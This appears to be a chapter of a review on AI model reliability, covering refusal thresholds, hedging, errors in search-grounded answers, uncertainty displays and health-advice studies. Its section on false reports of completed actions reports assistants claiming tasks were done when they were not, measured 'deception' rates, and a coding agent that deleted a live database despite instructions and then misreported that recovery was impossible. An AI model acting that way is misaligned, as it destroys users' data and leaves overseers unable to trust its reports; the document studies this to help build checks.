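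The evidence on whether people would actually leave is weaker, and it suggests they would stay. Up to 22% of replies in the experiment were refusals, yet the overall ratings, including the intention to use the assistant again, held steady. But participants stated that intention after about 17 minutes, which does not show that they would stay for a year. Each participant also saw only one assistant, whereas Xing's argument is about people who can switch to a rival.

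Companies have begun to offer more cautious models. GPT-5-mini declined far more SimpleQA questions than the older o4-mini, and ChatGPT's audience has kept growing since. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon declines or only partly answers about a third or more of the AA-Omniscience questions. Many other things affect how many people use a product, so this doesn't prove that caution drives no users away, but it does suggest that a product can stay commercially viable when its model is cautious on hard questions.

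Most everyday requests are easier than the questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, so an assistant with a low threshold for low-stakes requests would rarely need to decline them. Xing's objection is strong against a single high threshold for every request, but much weaker against one that rises with the harm a mistake could cause.

### Hedges, partial answers and clarifying questions

An assistant can often do better than choose between a flat statement and a refusal. A hedged answer is worth a little less than a plain one when it is right, because the user has to check it. It does less harm when it is wrong, for the same reason. Suppose a plain wrong answer costs 9, a hedged right answer is worth 0.7 and a hedged wrong answer costs 1. Comparing the average values gives three ranges:

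- below 59% confidence, decline
- from 59% to 96%, give the answer with a hedge
- above 96%, answer plainly

If it couldn't hedge, the assistant would have to decline whenever its confidence was below 90%. These numbers are illustrative and hold only if users take the hedge seriously. Kalai and colleagues warn that some users ignore low-confidence warnings. For those users, a hedged wrong answer carries the full penalty of 9, so the assistant should decline rather than hedge.

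An assistant can give a partial answer by applying the threshold to each statement separately. If a user asks about a medicine, it might explain what the medicine treats, which it is likely to get right, and leave out the dose. It can also give a less precise answer that is more likely to be true, such as "in the 1850s" instead of guessing "in 1853". Current tests do little to encourage either approach. In AA-Omniscience, a partially correct answer adds nothing to the net score, even if it would be close enough for many purposes.

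Clarifying questions help when the assistant is unsure what the user means. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants "What does PGGB stand for?" and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A careful human assistant would have asked where the user had seen the letters. If the user had replied that they were in a film's credits, it would have been much easier to identify the Production Guild of Great Britain.

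Whether to ask a clarifying question depends on how much the reply would improve the answer. Suppose a question has two equally likely meanings, the assistant would be right 95% of the time if it knew which one the user meant, and L is 3. If it picks a meaning, it has a 47.5% chance of being right, and the average value of answering is −1.1. If it asks first, the average value is 0.8, less a deduction for the user's extra effort. Asking is much better than guessing or declining, unless the user finds it very tiresome. When the two answers are short, giving both and naming the assumption behind each saves the user a step. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested seldom did this.

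OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Kalai and colleagues point out that the December 2025 version ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much. Any penalty L above zero for a wrong answer produces that order, so the ranking fits a confidence threshold of 20% as well as one of 99%. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that, under the Model Spec, indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong.

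In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, harm minimisation and care, and explained that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. For uncertain answers, that judgement includes estimating L. A question about a lethal dose may come from a crime novelist or from a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets, and the assistant has to work out which from a few lines of text.

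## Connecting the assistant to sources and tools

A model without search may have no information about who won last week's election. With search it can find the result, but it can also pick a poor page, misread a good one or cite a page that doesn't contain the claim. If the assistant can also send emails and book tables, it can report that it has done so when it hasn't.

### Where errors enter a searched answer

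Most of the examples here come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. EBU members asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in May and June 2025.

The model first determines whether to search. If it answers from its training text when a fact has since changed, the answer is out of date and often has no source. Weeks after Leo XIV became pope, Gemini named Francis as pope in answer to a Dutch broadcaster's question and gave no link. Jackson and colleagues note that badly calibrated models search when they don't need to and fail to search when they do. For this reason, they suggest that a model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had little factual knowledge but guessed less than most, may suit work with tools.

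Next, the model writes a query. If the query doesn't match the question's meaning, the search returns pages on the wrong subject. When the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne asked why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, Perplexity's links included an article on a Ukrainian band's Eurovision costumes. A failed search can also produce a false claim that the information doesn't exist. ChatGPT wrongly answered that the German broadcaster ZDF had no information on the World Cup. After finding nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, Perplexity even wrote that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given one.

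When an assistant chooses among search results, it can repeat errors already on the page. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity presented a satirical column about Tesla owners as fact. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained that assistants treat all sources as equally reliable. The problem persisted into September 2026, when Reporters Without Borders found chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

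An assistant can still misread a good source. Gemini cited a White House page for its claim that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". According to the page, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death. A user can see that contradiction in the answer itself, but can catch the tariff error only by opening the page.

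The model can misstate what it has read when it writes the answer. Perplexity, for example, quoted a union leader in Birmingham as saying "drastic pay reductions" when she had said "savage pay cuts". Of the 1,053 answers in the study that contained a direct quote, 12% had a significant problem with quotation. Assistants also merged articles from different dates, which is especially harmful when a figure such as a death toll keeps changing.

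Assistants also make mistakes in their citations. Most often, they link to a real page that doesn't contain the claim, which Yle's journalists called a "ceremonial citation". Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also produced links to pages that never existed. A developer can prevent invented links by having the software copy addresses from the search results instead of letting the model write them, but the software can still attach a real address to the wrong sentence.

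Small failure rates add up over these six steps, as they do over the statements in a long answer. If each step worked 97% of the time and any failure led to a wrong answer, about one answer in six would be wrong.

### How much search helps

Search greatly improves accuracy on settled facts. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o built for web search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly. GPT-4o alone had answered about 38% correctly. The models are old, but the comparison is unusually direct. SimpleQA suits search very well, though, because each question has one short, unchanging answer that appears on some web page.

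Search can do harm when the false version of a story is easier to find than the true one. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots on false claims in circulation. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated such claims twice as often as a year earlier. Over the same period, developers gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, according to NewsGuard figures quoted by the EBU and BBC. Because the two changes happened together, these figures can't separate the effect of search from the effect of declining fewer questions.

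More recent results are better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard wrote queries based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and passed on falsehoods uncritically less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, so a user who has tested a chatbot and trusts it shouldn't assume the summaries are as reliable.

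Developers can also restrict what the assistant can read. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* concludes that a curated database of evidence is the most promising aid to automated fact-checking, and that web search also shows some promise. A curated collection largely removes the risk of choosing a bad page, but somebody has to keep it current. Most of the claims in the Stanford tests predated the evaluation, so results could be worse for breaking news.

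### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The EBU and BBC study involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The broadcasters asked the free versions of the four assistants 30 common questions, drawn from questions audiences had asked. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source doesn't have).

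| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The widely reported 45% figure includes answers with missing links or too little context, so it isn't a hallucination rate. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, with little difference between assistants (18% to 22%). Gemini did worse than the others overall, nearly all because of sourcing problems. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers had a significant problem of some kind.

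The sourcing column comes closest to measuring how often a cited page fails to support an answer. Journalists judged whether the sources supported the claims, but they also marked down answers without sources. Some 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, and 54% credited a source wrongly or in a way nobody could verify. For the other three assistants together, 18% of answers had significant sourcing problems. These are shares of answers, so we can't infer from them what proportion of individual links were bad.

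The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users don't do, and Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" above links to other sites. The judges also had an interest in the outcome, since broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, and Canada's public broadcaster is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the published examples include plenty of errors that anyone would recognise.

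Error rates depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added. One BBC journalist noted that Gemini gave an explanation when the right answer was "we don't know".

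In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in the December 2024 round to 37% in the later one. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but the rounds had only 362 and 237 answers, so that difference could be chance. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds. Its sourcing improved but its accuracy didn't, which suggests that OpenAI had improved the search and citation software more than the model. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants, so the real improvement may have been larger.

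All of those models are now out of date. The EBU wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, according to its *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), but it was still citing the same figures in July 2026. By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's international survey used chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

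### Full Fact's tests on fresh claims

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published a newer and harder test in August. It asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after publishing its own articles about them. It found 39 major errors from ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini, most of them about pictures and videos. Four models mistook an AI-generated image of Earth for a real one from the Artemis II moon mission, and Grok mistook a video of a fire in Saudi Arabia for footage of Tel Aviv.

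Publishing a correction helped, but not reliably. Only six mistakes are listed after publication, none involving ChatGPT. Two Gemini models still accepted the Artemis image. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and still dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. An assistant that simply became more suspicious of pictures would make more errors like this.

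Full Fact chose claims that were already misleading people, so its results don't give an error rate for ordinary questions. They do show that relying on search is risky in the first hours of a rumour, when the posts spreading it may be the only pages to find. This may also be why the results look so much worse than those of NPR and NewsGuard, published two days later, if the narratives they tested had been public for longer.

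Assistants do better on ordinary civic questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading models 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood on the sensitive questions. But models repeatedly gave old figures as current, and gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Someone in Scotland could get a real rule, correctly cited from an official source, that applies in England but not in Scotland.

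### Errors a model invents and errors it copies

Bixonimania is a fake disease that researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented in 2024 to see whether chatbots would repeat it. It supposedly causes sore eyes and darkened skin around them, and results from blue light from screens. The team described it in a blog post and then in two papers on a preprint server, which hosts research before peer review.

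They made the joke obvious to anyone who read the papers. Doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eye complaints. The lead author worked at a made-up university in a made-up Californian city. The acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and the funding came partly from the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation".

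Chatbots still presented bixonimania as real. Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. By 2026 some chatbots were suggesting it to users who had only listed symptoms. People made the same mistake. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the preprints, and the journal retracted the paper in March 2026. After *Nature* reported the experiment in April, several assistants began answering correctly.

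Claude invented the 27% in Illingworth's paper, whereas Copilot accurately repeated a claim about bixonimania from a published text. Opening the paper shows that nothing supports the 27%, but opening the published text seems to confirm the bixonimania claim. Both are hallucinations, but they call for different remedies. A developer can catch invented claims by comparing each sentence of the answer with the page it cites. The bixonimania claim would pass that check, so the assistant also has to judge the source, by noticing the absurd funding statement or by looking for independent confirmation.

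Readers cannot easily tell from a list of links whether the sources are independent. Before the retraction, a search could have turned up a blog post, two preprints and a journal article, all based on one hoax. Propagandists use the same method. Euronews (2025) describes a fabricated news report that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated it as fact, and several cited the Pravda network, a Russian operation that creates false news sites.

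It isn't always clear which type of error has occurred. The bixonimania papers may have reached the chatbots through a search or through their training text, and users can't tell which from an answer without links. Even when there are links, only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

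### When the source is the user's own data

An assistant that reads a user's email follows much the same steps as one that searches the web, and it can fail at any of them. It may merge messages from different dates, as the assistants in the broadcasters' study did with news articles, and give the old time for a meeting that has moved. If a calendar search fails and the model treats the empty result as an empty calendar, it may report that the user is free all afternoon.

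Apple's notification summaries are the best-known case. In December 2024, an iPhone summary of BBC News alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps. The error became public because millions of people could compare the summary with the news, whereas only the sender and recipient could notice an error in the summary of a private message.

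A model can also describe data that it never received. OpenAI tested its models on questions about charts after removing the images. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In everyday use, someone could forget to attach a photo of a bill and still get a summary of it. The software can easily prevent this by checking for an attachment.

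### False reports of completed actions

An assistant sends an email in much the same way as it runs a search. The model writes a request, and the assistant's software carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes its report to the user, and nothing in the basic procedure prevents it from writing "I've sent the email" when the email wasn't sent.

An assistant's claim to have finished a task can be false because the model never wrote the request to the tool, ignored an error the tool returned, or made up a result without waiting for the real one. The claim can also be only partly true, as when the assistant sent an email but to the wrong person. Training may make false claims more likely. If a grader sees only the final message, a convincing claim to have finished the task earns the same score as finishing it, just as a lucky guess earns full marks on a test of accuracy.

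Developers publish few figures on how often assistants falsely claim to have completed a task. When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI reported finding "deception" in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses, in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. That category includes false claims of completion but also overconfidence about uncertain answers, so the rate for false claims of completion alone must be lower. Both models are more than a year old, and assistants now carry out far more actions than they did then.

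A case from July 2025 shows how such a report can mislead someone who is paying close attention. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, despite instructions to change nothing. The agent then reported that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data, which he would have lost permanently if he had believed the report.

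False reports of completed tasks are harder to notice than false facts. A birthday or a tax rate is recorded outside the conversation, so the user may happen to see a source that contradicts the assistant. An unsent email leaves nothing for the user to come across, and the lack of a reply may not raise suspicion because people often don't reply. The user also delegated the task to stop thinking about it, so they may discover the error only after a deadline has passed or when a restaurant has no table for them. If an assistant falsely reported success on 2% of tasks, someone who delegated 50 tasks a month would have about one undone task a month and wouldn't know which one.

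Asking the assistant "Did you really send it?" is weak protection against a false claim, because the same model generates the answer. Useful evidence has to come from the software that carries out the action. If that software logs every request and its result, a developer can block the words "I've sent it" when the log contains no successful send. Users can confirm the send from a receipt that the email program generates, with a link to the sent message. The assistant can also check separately, for instance by looking in the sent folder before it reports back.

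A confirmation screen before the action catches different errors. If it displays the recipient, date and amount exactly as the software will use them, the user can notice that the assistant has chosen the wrong person named Sam. The screen can't show whether the message later failed to send, so the user also needs a receipt. Even a receipt can be inconclusive, because a booking site may acknowledge a request that the restaurant hasn't yet accepted. In that case, the assistant can accurately report the booking only as "requested, not yet confirmed."

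A user who has to confirm every trivial step will soon confirm without reading. It makes sense to require confirmation for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people, but not for setting a kitchen timer.

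## Showing users how sure the assistant is

When an assistant does answer, it can also show how likely the answer is to be right. It can hedge, give a percentage, highlight the doubtful words, list alternative answers or link to a source. These signals can be wrong, as when the assistant shows high confidence in a false answer, and users can ignore or misread the ones that are right.

### Where the signal comes from

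A hedge or a percentage usually comes from the model's stated confidence, which is easy to get from any model but tends to be too high.

Highlighting of uncertain words is usually based on token probabilities, which the model computes anyway as it writes. Outside developers can't always get these probabilities. Zong and colleagues could use them with a small Llama model but not with GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. When asked for the capital of France, for example, a model may split the probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", even though both give the same answer.

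An assistant can produce alternative answers by answering the same question several times, as in Kalai and colleagues' consistency check. A company that runs its own model can also train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, like Nguyen and colleagues' detector. Links show where an answer supposedly came from, not how sure the model is.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting hallucinations, using four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its main measure is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect method scores 100%. The table averages the results for one method of each kind, plus semantic entropy, a sampling method described below.

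| Source of the signal | Answering questions | Summarising | Using tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Token probabilities | 70% | 58% | 77% |
| Contradictions between samples | 67% | 63% | 64% |
| Semantic entropy | 62% | 53% | 62% (Llama models only) |
| Trained probe | 78% | 63% | 89% |

Stated confidence is a weak signal of whether an answer to a question is correct, and it is barely better than chance for summaries. The probe did best, but its training questions came from the same collections as its test questions. A real assistant gets a wider range of questions, so its probe would probably do worse. The ranking could also differ for large commercial models.

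### Semantic entropy and what came after it

The best-known sampling method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested on six open models and GPT-4 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The software samples several answers, ten in most of their tests, and groups two answers together if each implies the other. It then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups by calculating the entropy, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over all groups, where p is the share of answers in each group.

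*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Canada as "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Two of the answers mean the same thing, so the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, and the entropy is 1.5 bits, which is a clear warning. If the model had answered "Toronto" all four times, the entropy would be zero, but the answer would still be wrong because the capital is Ottawa.

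Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 79% on the measure used in the table, compared with 69% for entropy calculated from the wording alone. Semantic entropy can raise false alarms when answers differ only in detail. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date, and the software treated these as conflicting answers.

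For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues used software to split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims. The software then wrote questions that each claim would answer and put them to GPT-4. This method can flag a single doubtful claim in a paragraph, but it requires many extra requests to the model.

Semantic entropy cannot catch errors that a model makes every time, and Farquhar and colleagues did not aim to catch them. Post-training probably makes the method miss more errors, because it can leave a model giving very similar answers even when it is unsure. This may be one reason semantic entropy scored only 62% on questions in Li and colleagues' newer comparison. They also took five samples instead of ten and used different questions, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

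Later methods need less computation or draw on more signals. One approach, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Kossen and colleagues, trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, this probe averaged 71% on questions, well above semantic entropy itself. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), by Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, also uses one answer, combining the average and the peak of the model's uncertainty about the next token. Across ten models, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that need several answers.

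*BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with 30 other features, including whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Its best run scored 82%, compared with 60% for semantic entropy alone.

### What users infer from an answer

Even a good internal estimate of an assistant's certainty doesn't help users who can't see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information fails to reach users. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. According to UC Irvine's summary (2025), its main finding was that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models.

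The experiments involved 301 people in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' own probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75–78% of the time. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59–60% of the time.

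In a second experiment, the researchers varied the hedge ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. People's confidence rose with the certainty of the hedge, as it should, but also with the length of the explanation. Longer explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a hedge. An assistant that gives longer explanations than necessary may therefore make users overconfident in its answers.

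To estimate the effect of honest hedging, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the hedge happened to match the model's probability. In those cases, people judged the reliability of the model's answers much better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. A warning helps users decide what to check, but they still need a source for the right answer.

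### What a hedge changes

In an earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. All but one group also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were deliberately wrong. In two of the groups, a random half of the answers included a hedge. One group read first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other read impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

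| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference, mainly by reducing overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people in the group shown these hedges answered correctly 44% of the time if it didn't hedge and 52% of the time if it did. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy only from 92% to 89%. They also reported searching the internet more often after a hedge (34% against 23%).

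Nearly half of the hedged wrong answers still misled people. The hedges were also a commercial drawback, since willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. The group without AI did comparatively well partly because the AI was wrong half the time, making it far less reliable than a current assistant. Because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, the experiment measures only the effect of the wording. People might heed hedges more if they reliably marked the doubtful answers.

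More recent work also finds that people notice an AI's certainty but adjust their own confidence only slightly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their decisions averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.5 to 5.7 when it was low. The type of explanation made no difference.

### What a flag is worth

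Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. A flag marks 20 of the 100 as doubtful, of which 8 are wrong and 12 are right.

| | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| All | 100 | 10 | 10% |

A user who properly checks the 20 flagged answers catches 8 errors. Checking 20 answers at random would catch 2 on average. At Illingworth's estimate of two minutes per check, checking the flagged answers takes 40 minutes, or 5 minutes per error found. Checking all 100 answers would take 200 minutes, or 20 minutes per error. The unflagged answers still contain two errors, which the user is now less likely to look for.

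The 12 false alarms are the weak point, because three in five checks find no error. A user who tires of this and checks only half of the flags can expect to catch 4 errors and miss 6. A stricter flag that marked 5 wrong answers and 3 right ones could then do better. It would leave more errors unflagged, but a user who trusted it enough to check all 8 flags would catch 5.

How quickly people stop responding to false alarms has to be measured. In the refusal experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explanations clearly helped only when refusals were rare. This result is at best a rough guide, because the experiment measured satisfaction rather than checking.

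False alarms also become a bigger problem as models improve. With GPT-5 mini, the confidence cutoff that Zong and colleagues tested flagged 66% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones. More than half of the model's answers to their difficult questions were wrong, so about four in five flagged answers would have been wrong. If the same rates held for an assistant that was wrong 10% of the time, about 7 wrong answers and 16 right ones would be flagged per 100. Fewer than one in three flagged answers would then be wrong, because there would be fewer errors to find. Developers therefore need to reset the cutoff when they change the model.

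### Choosing what to display

Confidence expressed in words is easy to read but imprecise. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's". The last two phrases mean almost the same thing, so a developer should choose a few phrases, test them on users and match each to a measured accuracy. Numbers are more precise, but Kim and colleagues cite research showing that even experts often misread them.

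Confidence scores can also mislead users by looking authoritative. In ten experiments on fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people relied too much on an AI assistant when it gave verdicts and confidence scores, but not when it showed only search results and excerpts of evidence. Because the assistant showed verdicts and scores together, the experiments don't prove that scores alone are harmful.

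If the assistant hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones to check. Marking only the doubtful answers avoids this, but users may take the absence of a mark as a guarantee. One of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time". The assistant could state how often its unmarked answers are wrong, which is 1 in 40 in the example above.

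**The whole answer or single claims.** Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily make people more careful, although marking single claims could help them spot one doubtful dose in a long, otherwise safe answer. They gave 192 US graduates eight medical questions with prepared answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no confidence signal. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or words shaded in red according to their token probabilities.

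| Display | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| One score | 66% | no significant change | 62% |
| Score for each step | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | no significant change | 65% |

Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them open fewer links and run fewer searches, perhaps because they treated the breakdown as a check. No display significantly changed accuracy. Better estimates might have helped, since the scores came from an older model and were often too high, and each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty. Without evidence that they do, it seems safer to mark a doubtful claim and put the relevant source next to it than to display the model's confidence across the whole answer.

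An explanation is a poor substitute for a source. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37% of questions correctly without help and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left accuracy at 49%, although people's confidence had risen. Sources help more if people read them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one experiment in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers and another in which citations raised trust even when the support was weak. Quoting the supporting passage is therefore better than giving only a link, since most users won't click it.

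Listing alternative answers shows users when samples disagree. "Toronto or Montreal" at least prompts the user to look up the capital, though the user may also assume that one of the two must be right. The experiments described here didn't test such lists.

Spoken answers can't include highlights or links, and listeners can't glance back to check which claim was hedged. Steyvers, Kim, Villavicencio and their colleagues all tested written answers, so their results may not apply to speech. A short first-person hedge is the easiest of these signals to say aloud, and it should come directly before the doubtful claim. The assistant can then send the source to the user's phone, and for a drug dose or a payment, it can ask the user to read the details on a screen before acting.

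## Testing assistants on health questions

Studies of assistants' medical advice have reached very different results. In some, doctors prefer a model's answers to those of other doctors, while in others a model underestimates half of the emergencies. Much of the difference comes from the design of the tests, so a reader needs to know which models the researchers used, who wrote the questions, whether real people took part and what counted as harm. In most of these studies, an answer counts as harmful if it differs from what a few doctors agreed on beforehand. Hardly any follow people long enough to show whether anyone's health got worse.

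The usefulness of a test also depends on what the assistant is compared with. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Their alternatives at that point are a search engine, a relative's opinion or waiting to see what happens, so comparing the assistant with a perfect doctor tells them very little.

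### Chatbots compared with people's usual sources

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

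Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if they had the symptoms at home. They chose a course of action and named the medical conditions they based it on. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

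When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If the chatbot users named one a third of the time, the control group would have done so about 47% of the time.

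The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Across all four groups, 43.0% of choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The chatbots made people worse at identifying the cause of their symptoms but had no clear effect on where they chose to go for help. The second result matters more for health, because someone who needs to go to hospital can do so without knowing the name of their condition.

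One expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* called the comparison between the models alone and the models with users "somewhat misleading", because people experienced with language models had probably written the direct queries. This is a fair objection to treating 94.9% as what users could have achieved, since the models received a complete description written by doctors, which no patient provides. The objection doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, whose participants started from the same scenarios as the chatbot users.

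### Where the information was lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with users, or about 69% on average. The success rate had fallen by about 26 percentage points by this stage, and it fell by at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's final answer.

The first loss came largely from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Users mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which led the model to give narrow answers.

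In the clearest example, two people described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. As Bean and colleagues point out, only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important warning sign for bleeding, but a patient can't be expected to know this. GPT-4o could have asked the first user how the headache began before recommending rest.

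The second loss came when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Bean and colleagues thought two users had judged the chatbot as if it were a person, for reasons such as "the AI seemed pretty confident".

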